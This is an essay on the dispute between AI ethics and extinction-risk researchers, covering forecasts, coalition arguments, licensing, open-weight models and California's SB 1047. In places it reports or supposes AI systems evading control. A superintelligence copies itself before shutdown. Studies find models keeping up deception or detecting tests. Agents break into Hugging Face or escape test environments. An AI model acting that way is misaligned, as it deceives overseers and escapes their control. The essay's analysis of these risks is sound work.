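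*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) similarly found plenty of criticism of extinction talk in interviews and opinion pieces, but hardly any academic papers that developed it rigorously. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so this isn't a neutral source either. But anyone can check the claim, and it was probably fair about much of what critics said in 2023. Critics do have arguments, though. Richards and colleagues made one about what an AI would physically need in order to kill people, and Narayanan has since co-written a detailed attack on the extinction probabilities.

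### Could people simply stop it?

Richards and colleagues think humanity would pass several checkpoints on the way to disaster and could stop at any of them. Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after somebody builds a superintelligence are nearly useless. They argue that a system better than people at almost everything could make money on financial markets, persuade people to work for it, and break into military networks that nobody had given it access to. It would also foresee that someone might shut it down, and could copy itself elsewhere first.

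All of this is a bit unsatisfying because it follows so easily from the definition of superintelligence. A machine that is by definition better at planning, hacking and persuasion than everyone trying to stop it will win. A sceptic will ask whether anyone could build such a machine, and whether intelligence is enough to get around a shortage of chips or a locked door. Swoboda and colleagues have shown only that the later checkpoints are unreliable if the first premise of the priority argument is true.

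Stopping before anyone builds it looks more promising to them, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and then cooperate. Models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and a company that is ahead has good commercial reasons to think its own model is fine. Swoboda and colleagues observe that no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter asked for. Anthropic's partial pause in 2026 improved the record a little, but it was short and involved only one company, and a pause is useful only if every developer joins it.

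Swoboda and colleagues also examine the argument that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious. On this view, there are already good reasons to address those weaknesses, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. They reply that the claim about human weakness is either doubtful or empty. Several groups of researchers might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combined their results. One can insist that the combining was careless, but then every technological accident counts as human weakness, and the claim is no help in deciding what to fix. Finding out which kinds of carelessness could lead to extinction would require studying how extinction might happen, which is the research that was supposed to be unnecessary.

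### Numbers without a track record

Narayanan and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor object to the probabilities themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic.

One way to estimate the risk of extinction from AI is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases of humanity losing control to a machine. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, neither of which is much help. Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size and roughly how large an impact would be catastrophic. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and politics.

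Estimates of the risk therefore rest on personal judgement, and they differ enormously. The 2022 tournament paid AI experts and superforecasters to try to persuade one another for months, but few changed their minds. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

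Narayanan and Kapoor show why forecasters' track records can't tell us whom to trust about very rare events. If two forecasters knew the true probability of everything, but one never gave a figure below 1%, she could overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet we would need about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure she was the worse forecaster under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A good record on elections therefore can't show that someone is good at telling a 1% chance of extinction from a negligible one.

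This is a very good argument against quoting such figures as if they were measurements, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented event and has no better track record.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, thinks policymakers should ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, so that they don't mistake ignorance for reassurance. Suppose you have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one face in six has a star, but the chance of rolling a star could be as high as four in six, because the three unseen faces might all have stars. If you had to give a single probability, you might say one in three, because one of the three faces you have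 seen has a star. Similarly, an expert who gives a 25% chance of extinction may have fairly complete evidence that points to 25%, or she may have almost no evidence, with the little she has running three to one against extinction.

Evidence from 2026 has made loss of control easier to believe in, but it has not shown how likely extinction is. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote in May that there was still little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk. He cites one study in which models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time and another in which they recommended tactical nuclear strikes in 95% of simulations, but nobody knows how far people in a real crisis would defer to them. The Hugging Face break-in two months later supports the premise that AI systems may do things their makers do not want, but getting into one company's infrastructure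 is far short of overpowering humanity. The forecasts Lohn cites agree no better than the older ones. In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, while a group of worried experts put it at 25%.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to forecasts as an academic exercise, or to companies and other private bodies using them. So their argument counts much more strongly against a ban on certain models than against a foundation spending its own money on alignment. Unlike a donor, who can act on a hunch, a government has to justify a restriction to people who don't share its beliefs, and how much proof it needs depends partly on how heavily the restriction would burden them.

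### Who bears the harm

Many ethicists would object to the ranking even if the estimates were reliable. Extinction would kill everyone, while a faulty benefits system mostly harms people who were already poor, and often saves money for someone else. A comparison of expected deaths leaves this out. Shulman and Thornley, for example, assume that everybody has the same chance of dying in a catastrophe and multiply that chance by the number of people. This is a sensible way to estimate how many lives a policy would save, but it doesn't settle whether a government owes something to the people its own software has wronged.

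Precaution also burdens some people more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting open-weight models, which deprives people who would have benefited from them because of a danger that others consider speculative. Ethicists have heard sacrifices justified as being for everyone's good before, usually by people who didn't have to make them.

These are good reasons not to let a single total decide everything, but how much they matter depends on the probability of extinction. If the chance that everyone dies is one in ten, the poor are in as much danger as anyone else, and putting extinction second would serve them badly. If it is one in ten thousand, a government could reasonably decide that its obligations to people it has already harmed come first. The objection about justice therefore does not replace the argument about probability, though people sometimes use it that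 way.

### If everyone agreed on the probability

Some people conclude that the two communities should debate how large the extinction risk is, rather than whether one concern distracts from the other, because agreeing on the risk would end the quarrel. It certainly would if they agreed that the risk was practically zero. Nobody would then have a reason to fund research on extinction, and a company that warned of it would be either mistaken or using the warning as advertising.

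Agreement that the risk is high would also settle a lot. Few people would keep making the distraction argument if they thought they and their children had a one in ten chance of being killed. Ethicists would have less reason to suspect the motives of people who work on alignment, and most would presumably want some of that work to continue. But several disagreements would remain.

People can agree on the probability of doom and still feel differently about it. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, put it at 15% and considered herself an optimist about technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think that figure is about a thousand times too high for an optimist. People who agree on the number could also want opposite policies, since Bostrom's patient might accept a 15% risk and ask to have the operation at once. Even if the two communities agreed, they would still have to decide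 how much to spend on people AI is harming now. Even a very worried government doesn't spend its whole budget on one danger, and the probability of doom doesn't determine what it owes a man who lost his job because of a faulty algorithm.

The question of who should decide would also remain open, and would probably become more contentious. Even if people accept the same forecast of a large danger, some will want a small group of experts to act quickly. Others will want something like Landemore's citizens' assembly, because they think a decision that could kill everybody is the last one to leave to a small group.

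Agreement about the danger might even increase distrust of the companies. Gebru thinks Altman and Amodei exaggerate what their systems can do and want to regulate themselves. If she came to believe the systems were as dangerous as Amodei says, she would have to drop the complaint about exaggeration, but she would have a much stronger reason to object to self-regulation.

Agreement is also unlikely to come soon. A follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that many of the forecasters' disagreements came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. If careful forecasters could not agree after months of paid argument, people who already distrust each other probably won't agree by quarreling in public.

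## The view that the two concerns support each other

Several researchers think the two communities could work together without first agreeing on how likely extinction is, and said so years before the pause letter. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) described a dispute between "presentists", who want people to concentrate on existing AI, and "futurists", who worry about radically more capable systems. Baum thought both groups would do better to persuade more AI researchers to care about the social effects of their work, and to support technical research and policies with benefits both now and later. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected.

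The claim that the two concerns are compatible may mean only that one person can worry about both, which hardly anyone denies. The claims that work on one helps with the other, or that the two communities should want the same laws, are much more interesting. Advocates of cooperation usually establish the first claim easily but have more trouble with the other two.

### Four questions behind two labels

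According to Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, people who call an issue "near-term" or "long-term" may be answering any of four questions:

- Capabilities: does the issue concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: will people feel the effects now or far in the future?
- Certainty: do researchers understand the problem well, or is it speculative?
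- Extremity: could the effects be exceptionally large?

Each question has a range of answers, and the answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. For example, today's data-hungry applications may be causing a lasting change in what people expect to keep private. Prunkl and Whittlestone do much of their research on questions like this because they think others have neglected them. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit the usual labels either, because it was a loss of control that did immediate damage.

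The labels have also led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's case for extinction risk by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to start working on the danger right away.

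The four questions help clarify the debate, but they leave a real disagreement unresolved. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the tension between working on extreme problems and working on well-understood ones is a central cause of the divide. That tension is weaker now than when they wrote, because researchers can run safety experiments on capable models. But someone who thinks the worst off should be helped first will probably still choose to work on social justice, however precisely everyone describes their research. The four questions show that the concerns are compatible in principle and that there is plenty of research to do between the two camps, but not that either camp wants to do it.

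### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

Judges can agree on who should win a case without agreeing on a theory of justice. Sunstein (1995) named this kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. People agree on a result and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without bringing in their fundamental principles. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

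Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend the same approach for AI policy. They think it suits disagreements that are unlikely to be resolved soon, when there is also an urgent practical problem. The dispute over extinction clearly meets the first condition, since the forecasters of 2022 did little to change one another's views. It meets the second only if AI policy is urgent, which Stix and Maas admit they are assuming.

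An AI ethicist and an extinction-risk researcher could both support a law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to a public agency, without discussing superintelligence or what society owes the poor. The ethicist might support it because a woman refused benefits by a faulty system can rarely find out whether it has refused other people too, whereas an agency with enough reports could see the pattern. The researcher might support it because an agent that escapes from a test environment without hurting anyone is a valuable warning, and the company has a strong incentive to keep quiet about it.

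The ethicist and the extinction-risk researcher would still have to agree on what is in the incident-reporting bill. They would need to decide whether an unfair hiring decision counts as an incident, and whether hospitals and employers have to report or only the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The ethicist will probably want the agency to publish the reports so that victims and journalists can use them. The extinction-risk researcher may want some kept secret because they could teach someone how to build a weapon. A legislature willing to spend enough could accommodate both with a broad definition and a few exemptions. With a small budget, it would have to choose between their priorities, which might end the alliance.

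Stix and Maas anticipate this sort of problem. People who have not examined why they agree won't know when they are about to stop agreeing. They may also settle for a measure too early, when a longer argument would have led both sides to a better one. Or they may agree only on a phrase, such as "responsible AI development", which everyone can endorse because it commits them to nothing.

Sunstein (2007) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that agreement on abstractions such as freedom of speech helps people who disagree about a great deal to write a constitution. But courts can then spend a century or two deciding what freedom of speech requires. No court has the job of deciding what "responsible AI" requires, so Stix and Maas are right to insist on concrete policies.

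Stix and Maas also argue that a united community has more influence, citing examples from other technologies. Nanotechnology researchers fell out publicly in the early 2000s and, they suggest, missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA, and the meeting became a landmark in the field. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few specific goals, built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty. Three hand-picked cases can't show that unity made the difference. The missile scientists had also united against one particular weapon, an advantage the AI communities lack.

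Still, there is some evidence that this kind of agreement works in practice. By 2021 activists and lawyers from both sides had worked together for years on rules for military AI. Stix and Maas also see room for agreement on disinformation, on publishing research that others could misuse, and on technology that lets authorities shape what people think. On the last of these, an ethicist may be thinking of manipulative advertising and a longtermist of a regime that makes its values permanent, but both would want the operators of such systems to be accountable.

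### How present harms could build up

Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who signed the one-sentence statement from the ethics side, offers a reason for concern that both communities might share. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she argues that discussions of extinction focus too much on scenarios in which a superintelligent machine causes an abrupt, overwhelming disaster. Bostrom's paperclip-maker is the standard example. She calls this decisive existential risk, and contrasts it with accumulative existential risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

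An accumulative catastrophe would develop in stages:

1. Many different AI systems each do limited damage. One spreads fake videos, another puts people out of work, and a third helps criminals break into household devices.
2. The damage spreads from one part of society to others, as when lost jobs and rising inequality unsettle politics.
3. The disruptions amplify one another. A government steps up surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
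4. Society becomes less able to recover from each new shock, until one that it might once have absorbed brings down several vital systems together.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake material is so common that people can hardly hold a rational public debate. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Errors in AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover. In the decisive scenario, by contrast, a single machine acquires computing power, uses it to acquire more, and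 takes control of one system after another before anybody can stop it.

The weak point is the claim that civilisation would never recover. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, but she replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but most of the systems it disrupted recovered. Her 2040 scenario is also invented, and its final trigger, simultaneous attacks on three continents, is a large shock in itself. She wants researchers to test the idea with simulations. Until they do, it is reasonable to believe that present harms could contribute to a global catastrophe, but much less clear that they could make one permanent.

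The argument gives extinction-risk researchers a reason to care about some present harms, such as cybercrime, disinformation and extreme concentrations of wealth, but much less reason to care about others. A biased hiring program can be a serious injustice and add almost nothing to the chance of civilisational collapse, and Kasirzadeh notes that not all ethical risks have existential implications. Ethicists who adopted her argument as their main reason for working on AI would have to abandon much of their agenda. Many would also dislike the suggestion that discrimination matters because it might eventually endanger everybody, when the harm it does to people today is reason enough to oppose it.

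She recommends different institutions for her two kinds of risk. For a decisive catastrophe, she recommends central control of advanced AI development, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For an accumulative one, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for trouble that could spread between banks. She wants both, and they could exist together, but someone would have to decide how much money each gets.

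### The same companies

Another argument for cooperation is that a few companies decide what AI to build and when to release it, while the people who live with the results have little say. These companies may sell systems even if they are unreliable, harming the people affected by the errors, and they might get everyone killed if the systems are close to superintelligence. Advocates of a political coalition conclude that it hardly matters who is right about the technology, because the remedy in either case is to take power away from the companies through competition law, liability, copyright suits and limits on computing power.

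This is probably the most practical of the arguments, since it supplies an opponent and a list of things to do. Bristow and colleagues also find that both communities blame competitive pressure and weak accountability for much of what goes wrong. But the best policy depends on who is right about the technology. If AI systems are merely unreliable, many of them may still do more good than harm, and the sensible response is to regulate or ban particular uses. Stopping development makes much more sense if the systems might kill everyone.

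The harms also don't all come from the same companies. A welfare office can ruin people's lives with a crude scoring program from a small contractor, and action against OpenAI won't help them. Some of the proposed remedies could also address one concern while worsening the other. Competition law, for example, might weaken a monopoly by producing more rivals, which would alarm people worried about a race.

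Opposing the same AI companies doesn't settle the two communities' priorities. If their coalition got the government to set up an agency with a hundred inspectors, both communities would be pleased, but they would then disagree over how many inspectors should check hiring software and how many should check whether AI agents can escape. The coalition is also awkward for the extinction-risk side because some of the best-known researchers on that side work for those companies.

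### Stereotypes and real differences

Bristow and colleagues make a less ambitious case for cooperation. They think people exaggerate the conflict between the two groups. Both groups distrust technology companies and worry that design flaws built in now will be hard to undo, and both kinds of concern have supporters on the political left and right. Bristow and colleagues blame the exaggeration on two stereotypes that people treat as if they described everyone. One is the ethicist who sees AI's problems as social and dismisses recent progress as hype. The other is the person who fears extinction, sees the problems as technical and takes the hype at face value. These stereotypes leave out security professionals, open-source developers and people who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

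Stereotypes aside, the two groups still differ. Bristow and colleagues mention their different academic cultures and their disagreements about the probability of disaster, whose interests come first, and what developers can do. Ethicists think developers can and should fix the problems, even though they regard them as social, which ought to make them hard for an engineer to fix. The extinction-risk community regards the problems as technical, and so fixable by developers, but doubts that developers will succeed.

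This disagreement can lead people who share the goal of responsible AI to want quite different laws. If developers could make their products safe but don't bother, the obvious remedy is to hold them liable. If they don't know how, liability alone won't produce the knowledge, and there is a stronger case for paying for research or telling them to stop.

Bristow and colleagues infer from the two groups' overlapping aims that progress for one is likely to be progress for the other. This is sometimes true. Kasirzadeh points out, for example, that work on making models' decisions understandable began with social harms and developed into attempts to read the inner workings of models that might be dangerous. But overlapping aims don't show that this happens often. Whether one kind of work helps the other depends on the particular work, and on whether the two compete for the same people and money.

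### Separating a risk from its politics

Another proposal borrows from corporate risk management. A chemical company may have one executive who worries about spills and another who worries that the business will be obsolete in thirty years. A competent board estimates how likely each problem is and how bad it would be, rather than asking which executive is distracting it. It then decides whether to reduce the risk, stop the activity that causes it, pass the risk to someone else or accept it.

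People tend to answer two separate questions about AI together. One is how large the risk of extinction is. The other is how talk of that risk affects politics, including who gains money or influence. Someone can consistently think that a runaway AI is a real danger and that Altman's warnings about it are good advertising. They can also accept that the risk exists and decide that the government should tolerate it for now. Having that option may make it easier for a sceptic to discuss the risk at all.

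The separation would improve many arguments about AI, but they would still be political. Placing extinction on a chart of risks requires a probability and a way to compare the severity of different harms, and the two communities disagree about both. Some ethicists would object to including extinction at all, because they think that listing it among a government's official risks already gives power to the people who warn about it.

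### Ethicists who don't want an alliance

Some ethicists reject cooperation even where they might agree on a policy. Bender, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" with Gebru, published the essay "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical" in 2023. The word "schism" implies that the two fields were once united, but they developed largely separately. People who believe that the extinction-risk movement descends from eugenics will not see it as a former ally.

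Bristow and colleagues think such critics are a minority, but they give no count. Their caution in writing the essay suggests that relations were bad anyway. They withheld a number of their references because the topic was so sensitive, and they did not name the many people who gave them feedback.

They suggest that anyone put off by the movement's ideology distinguish the general idea of AI safety from particular versions of it. One can want to prevent AI disasters without believing that building a superintelligence is humanity's destiny. This answers the objection to the ideas but not the distrust among ethicists. They remember who kept quiet when Google forced Gebru out, and may also suspect that a better-funded partner will set the coalition's priorities. And if extinction-risk advocates supported a privacy law only because it would slow down AI companies, ethicists could reasonably wonder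 how long the support would last.

According to Bristow and colleagues, some ethicists would be more willing to cooperate if extinction-risk researchers admitted that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real, and so helps those companies continue doing harm. The researchers could easily admit that the companies benefit, but would find it harder to admit that this helps the companies do harm, because their own warnings would then be partly responsible.

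## Policy conflict over who may build and release powerful models

People who fear extinction often want only a few organisations to build the most powerful models, under close government supervision. Many ethicists think the concentration of AI in a few companies is already a large part of the problem. A measure that lowers the risk of extinction could therefore strengthen the companies that ethicists have spent years trying to hold to account. The conflict arises in debates about licences, the publication of model weights, control of computer chips, and proposals to slow AI development.

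### Licences for frontier models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes a detailed case for licensing. The paper argues that frontier models are hard to regulate for three reasons. A model may have a dangerous ability that its developers neither predicted nor noticed in testing. Once millions of people can use it, nobody can reliably prevent all misuse. Copies can also spread quickly through theft, leaks or publication. Fining a company afterwards is poor protection if its model has already helped somebody make a biological weapon.

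They propose building up to licences gradually:

1. AI ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives help write safety standards.
2. Developers report to a regulator what they are building and how.
3. A public authority checks whether they follow the standards, and can fine them or keep them out of the market.
4. If there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures look inadequate, developers need a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps to train one.

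A licence to release a model would resemble the approval a drug company needs before it can sell a medicine. A licence to train one is more unusual, but the United States already requires certificates for testing experimental aircraft and registration for laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens. Anderljung and colleagues think the training stage matters because someone could steal a model before its release, and a company may use one internally without ever releasing it.

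The proposal is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers too much. They warned that regulation can entrench companies that are already ahead and that companies may capture a regulator that has too little expertise. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers. The contributors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but also Hooker, who three years later objected to a slowdown that a few large companies would control. Contributors did not have to endorse every claim.

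The proposal's reputation suffered because Altman had asked Congress for much the same thing. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* reports that he wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Ethicists who already suspected the companies of writing their own rules could cite his request as strong evidence.

In June 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that a licensing law would be nearly impossible to enforce, because malicious developers would ignore it and the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, could be trained for under a million dollars. A licensing law would therefore help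 for a few years at most.

They also think it would concentrate power. If thousands of applications run on the same few models, a security flaw in one model affects every application that uses it. If employers all screen applicants with the same model, a mistake about one applicant could shut her out of every job she applies for, whereas separate systems might make different mistakes. The companies behind the models would also have great influence over what people can say and come to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have a varied group of academics, companies and non-profits build and test the most advanced models.

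The objection that anyone can evade a licensing law conflicts with the objection that it will leave the market to a handful of companies. Both can be true only if honest small developers obey the law and malicious ones don't, which is possible and would be a bad result. But training a frontier model is already too expensive for nearly everyone, so a licence that covers only those models would exclude few developers who could otherwise have built one. The danger is that the threshold will fall. As training gets cheaper, a government that wants to keep the same dangerous ability out of circulation has to require licences from smaller and smaller developers, and the law eventually reaches the universities and non-profits that Narayanan and Kapoor want to protect.

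Licensing also poses practical difficulties. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that drug-style approval suits frontier models, partly because the product is hard to define. A pill stays the same after approval, whereas customers adapt a model and connect it to other software. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that American constitutional law would not rule out licensing, but that a careless law would be easy to challenge in court. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* recommends incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight, which would let officials check companies' claims without creating a large new regulator. Audits would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model, but they would provide some of the outside scrutiny that ethicists fear losing under licensing.

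### Publishing a model's weights

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that the weights (trained parameters) of some future models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards or train the model further to give it harmful abilities, and the developer can't withdraw it.

Publishing the code of ordinary software tends to make it safer, because many people look for flaws and submit fixes. Seger and colleagues expect this to work less well for advanced models. Finding a flaw in a model takes a lot of time and computing power, there may be no simple fix, and the developer can't make anyone install an improved version, which criminals have reason to avoid.

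Seger and colleagues therefore suggest ways to get some of the benefits of openness without publishing the weights. A company could release a model in stages, give auditors and academics special access, or let verified partners download it. They admit that companies may give access to their friends, and that academics might be able to do good research only on the questions their access permits. After what happened to Gebru, ethicists are unlikely to trust a company to choose its own critics. Seger and colleagues suggest that an independent body decide who gets access, which would be a good answer if such a body existed and companies had to obey it.

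The main reply was *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 others, including Narayanan and Lazar. Several of the benefits they list matter directly to ethicists. Outside researchers and journalists can examine an open model without asking permission, and can repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and keep its patients' records there. People other than the developer can decide what the model should refuse to do. Kapoor and colleagues cite Gebru's work on facial recognition, among other studies, as evidence that members of the groups a technology harms often notice problems its developers missed.

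Anyone who wants to know how a bias got into a model needs the training data as well as the weights, and developers of open models often withhold the data. Openness also does little about the concentration of chip-making. Seger and colleagues add that publishing a model can make a large company stronger, because outsiders improve the model for free, the company puts their improvements into its products, and it can then hire the people who made them. They think citizens' assemblies and democratically chosen company boards would do more to spread control over AI.

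Kapoor and colleagues also ask how much risk an open model adds to what exists without it, which they call its marginal risk. If a model can describe a dangerous virus but the same description is on Wikipedia, publishing the model adds little risk. To show a marginal risk, a researcher has to describe the threat, establish how bad it already is and how well existing defences work, and show what the open model changes and how easily people could adapt. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from scams to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six.

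Their two examples gave different results. Open models added little risk when attackers used them to search for weaknesses in software, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. But the models greatly increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open image generator to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop or phone. Ethicists have their own reasons to want this present harm stopped, so the two communities don't divide neatly over open weights. Restricting open weights can protect the victims of fake images, but it can also make it harder for researchers to audit models.

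The paper has a large gap, however, if the worry is extinction. Kapoor and colleagues set aside AI takeover scenarios as "speculative" in a footnote, and they acknowledge that their test can't deal with risks nobody has thought of. They showed that the evidence against open models was weak in early 2024, but someone who fears losing control of a much more capable system will reply that the evidence might arrive only after somebody has released that system.

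Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones. It called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, urged the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024).

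By 2026 some supporters of safeguards had adopted the idea of marginal risk themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones. An open model that only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere adds minimal risk. This approach is much less restrictive than many open-source developers feared in 2023. But most evaluations still don't compare a new model systematically with what is already available, and testing has become harder because frontier models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

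The Hugging Face break-in complicates both sides' arguments. Kapoor and colleagues' reassuring result about software weaknesses depends on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption looks less secure now that a swarm of agents has broken into a company, and if someone published a model with the same abilities, no developer could switch off all the copies. But the agents belonged to OpenAI, and keeping its model closed did not prevent the attack.

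### SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, nearly became law. It would have required developers of the largest models, those that cost more than $100 million to train, to prepare safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut their models down, but it would not have required a licence. The aim was to prevent "critical harms" such as mass-casualty weapons and very destructive cyberattacks. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an early version also put duties on companies that supplied computing power, set up a state body to oversee developers, and included a public computing cluster, which could have helped researchers who don't work for a large company.

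SB 1047's subject was unusual, since other states were passing laws about present harms. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) contrasts it with Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and Utah's requirement that chatbots disclose that they are not human. This difference makes the bill a good test of whether people divide along the lines of the two communities.

Support for California's SB 1047 only partly followed the divide between the two communities. The extinction-risk side was clearly in favour. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. But another co-sponsor was Encode Justice, a youth organisation that began by campaigning against risk-scoring algorithms in California's bail system. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also backed the bill, and neither had much history of concern about superintelligence.

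The bill's opponents were just as mixed, and included OpenAI, Google and Meta. Meta's deputy privacy chief told lawmakers that it would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Meta had an interest in the outcome because it was publishing its own models, but Mozilla (2024) raised a similar objection and submitted comments with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models. The concern was reasonable, because a company that may be held responsible for what strangers do with its model has a good reason not to publish it, even if the law never mentions publication.

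Narayanan and Kapoor also opposed this kind of law. According to a Jotwell review of their later essay "AI as Normal Technology", they cite California's SB 1047 as an overly aggressive safety law, because measures designed now for a future superintelligence would probably miss their target. The reviewer adds that this argument doesn't apply to laws about misinformation, deepfakes or lost jobs. Someone could therefore reject SB 1047 and still want strict regulation of AI.

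In the fight over SB 1047, the established AI ethics institutes seem to have been much less prominent than the open-source groups. The fight is good evidence that extinction-risk advocates conflict with people who build open models, but weaker evidence that they conflict with people who work on discrimination or labour.

SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September because of concerns about which models it covered, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reports. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* explains that he objected to regulating models by size, because this would exempt a small model in a risky setting but cover a large one doing harmless work. Ethicists often make a similar point about crude scoring programs. But nobody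 proposed SB 1047 as protection against bad scoring programs, so the objection is a better argument for passing a second law about risky uses than for vetoing the first.

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which became law. It protects employees who report serious risks, a protection Whittaker had wanted for the ethicists at Google, and plans a public computing cluster. Legislators passed it by removing much of what had been controversial. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), they dropped a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who was covered. These changes greatly reduce the burden on small developers, but they also reduce it for large ones. The loss of the audits ought to concern both communities.

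### How much risk reduction would justify the harm

People on opposite sides of a bill like SB 1047 often suspect each other of having bad values. But they may disagree only about what the bill would achieve. Suppose a measure does present harm C and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by d. If the catastrophe would do harm L, the measure prevents d × L of harm on average, so it is worth having only if

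d × L > C.

In an example with invented numbers, a licensing law would do $50 billion of harm by raising prices and reducing the number of outsiders able to examine models, while a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm. The law would break even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 2,000.

Anna and Ben accept both figures and care about the same things. Anna supports the law because she thinks it would lower the probability by 1 in 500, which would prevent $200 billion of harm on average, four times what the law costs. Ben opposes it because he thinks it would lower the probability by only 1 in 20,000, which would prevent $5 billion of harm, a tenth of what it costs.

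| | Reduction in probability (d) | Average harm prevented (d × L) | Present harm (C) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 in 500 | $200 billion | $50 billion | Support |
| Ben | 1 in 20,000 | $5 billion | $50 billion | Oppose |

Even if Ben agrees with Anna that the probability of catastrophe is 10%, he might still expect dangerous developers to move abroad or ignore the law. Public arguments are mostly about how likely catastrophe is, but a legislator deciding how to vote needs to know how much a policy would change that likelihood.

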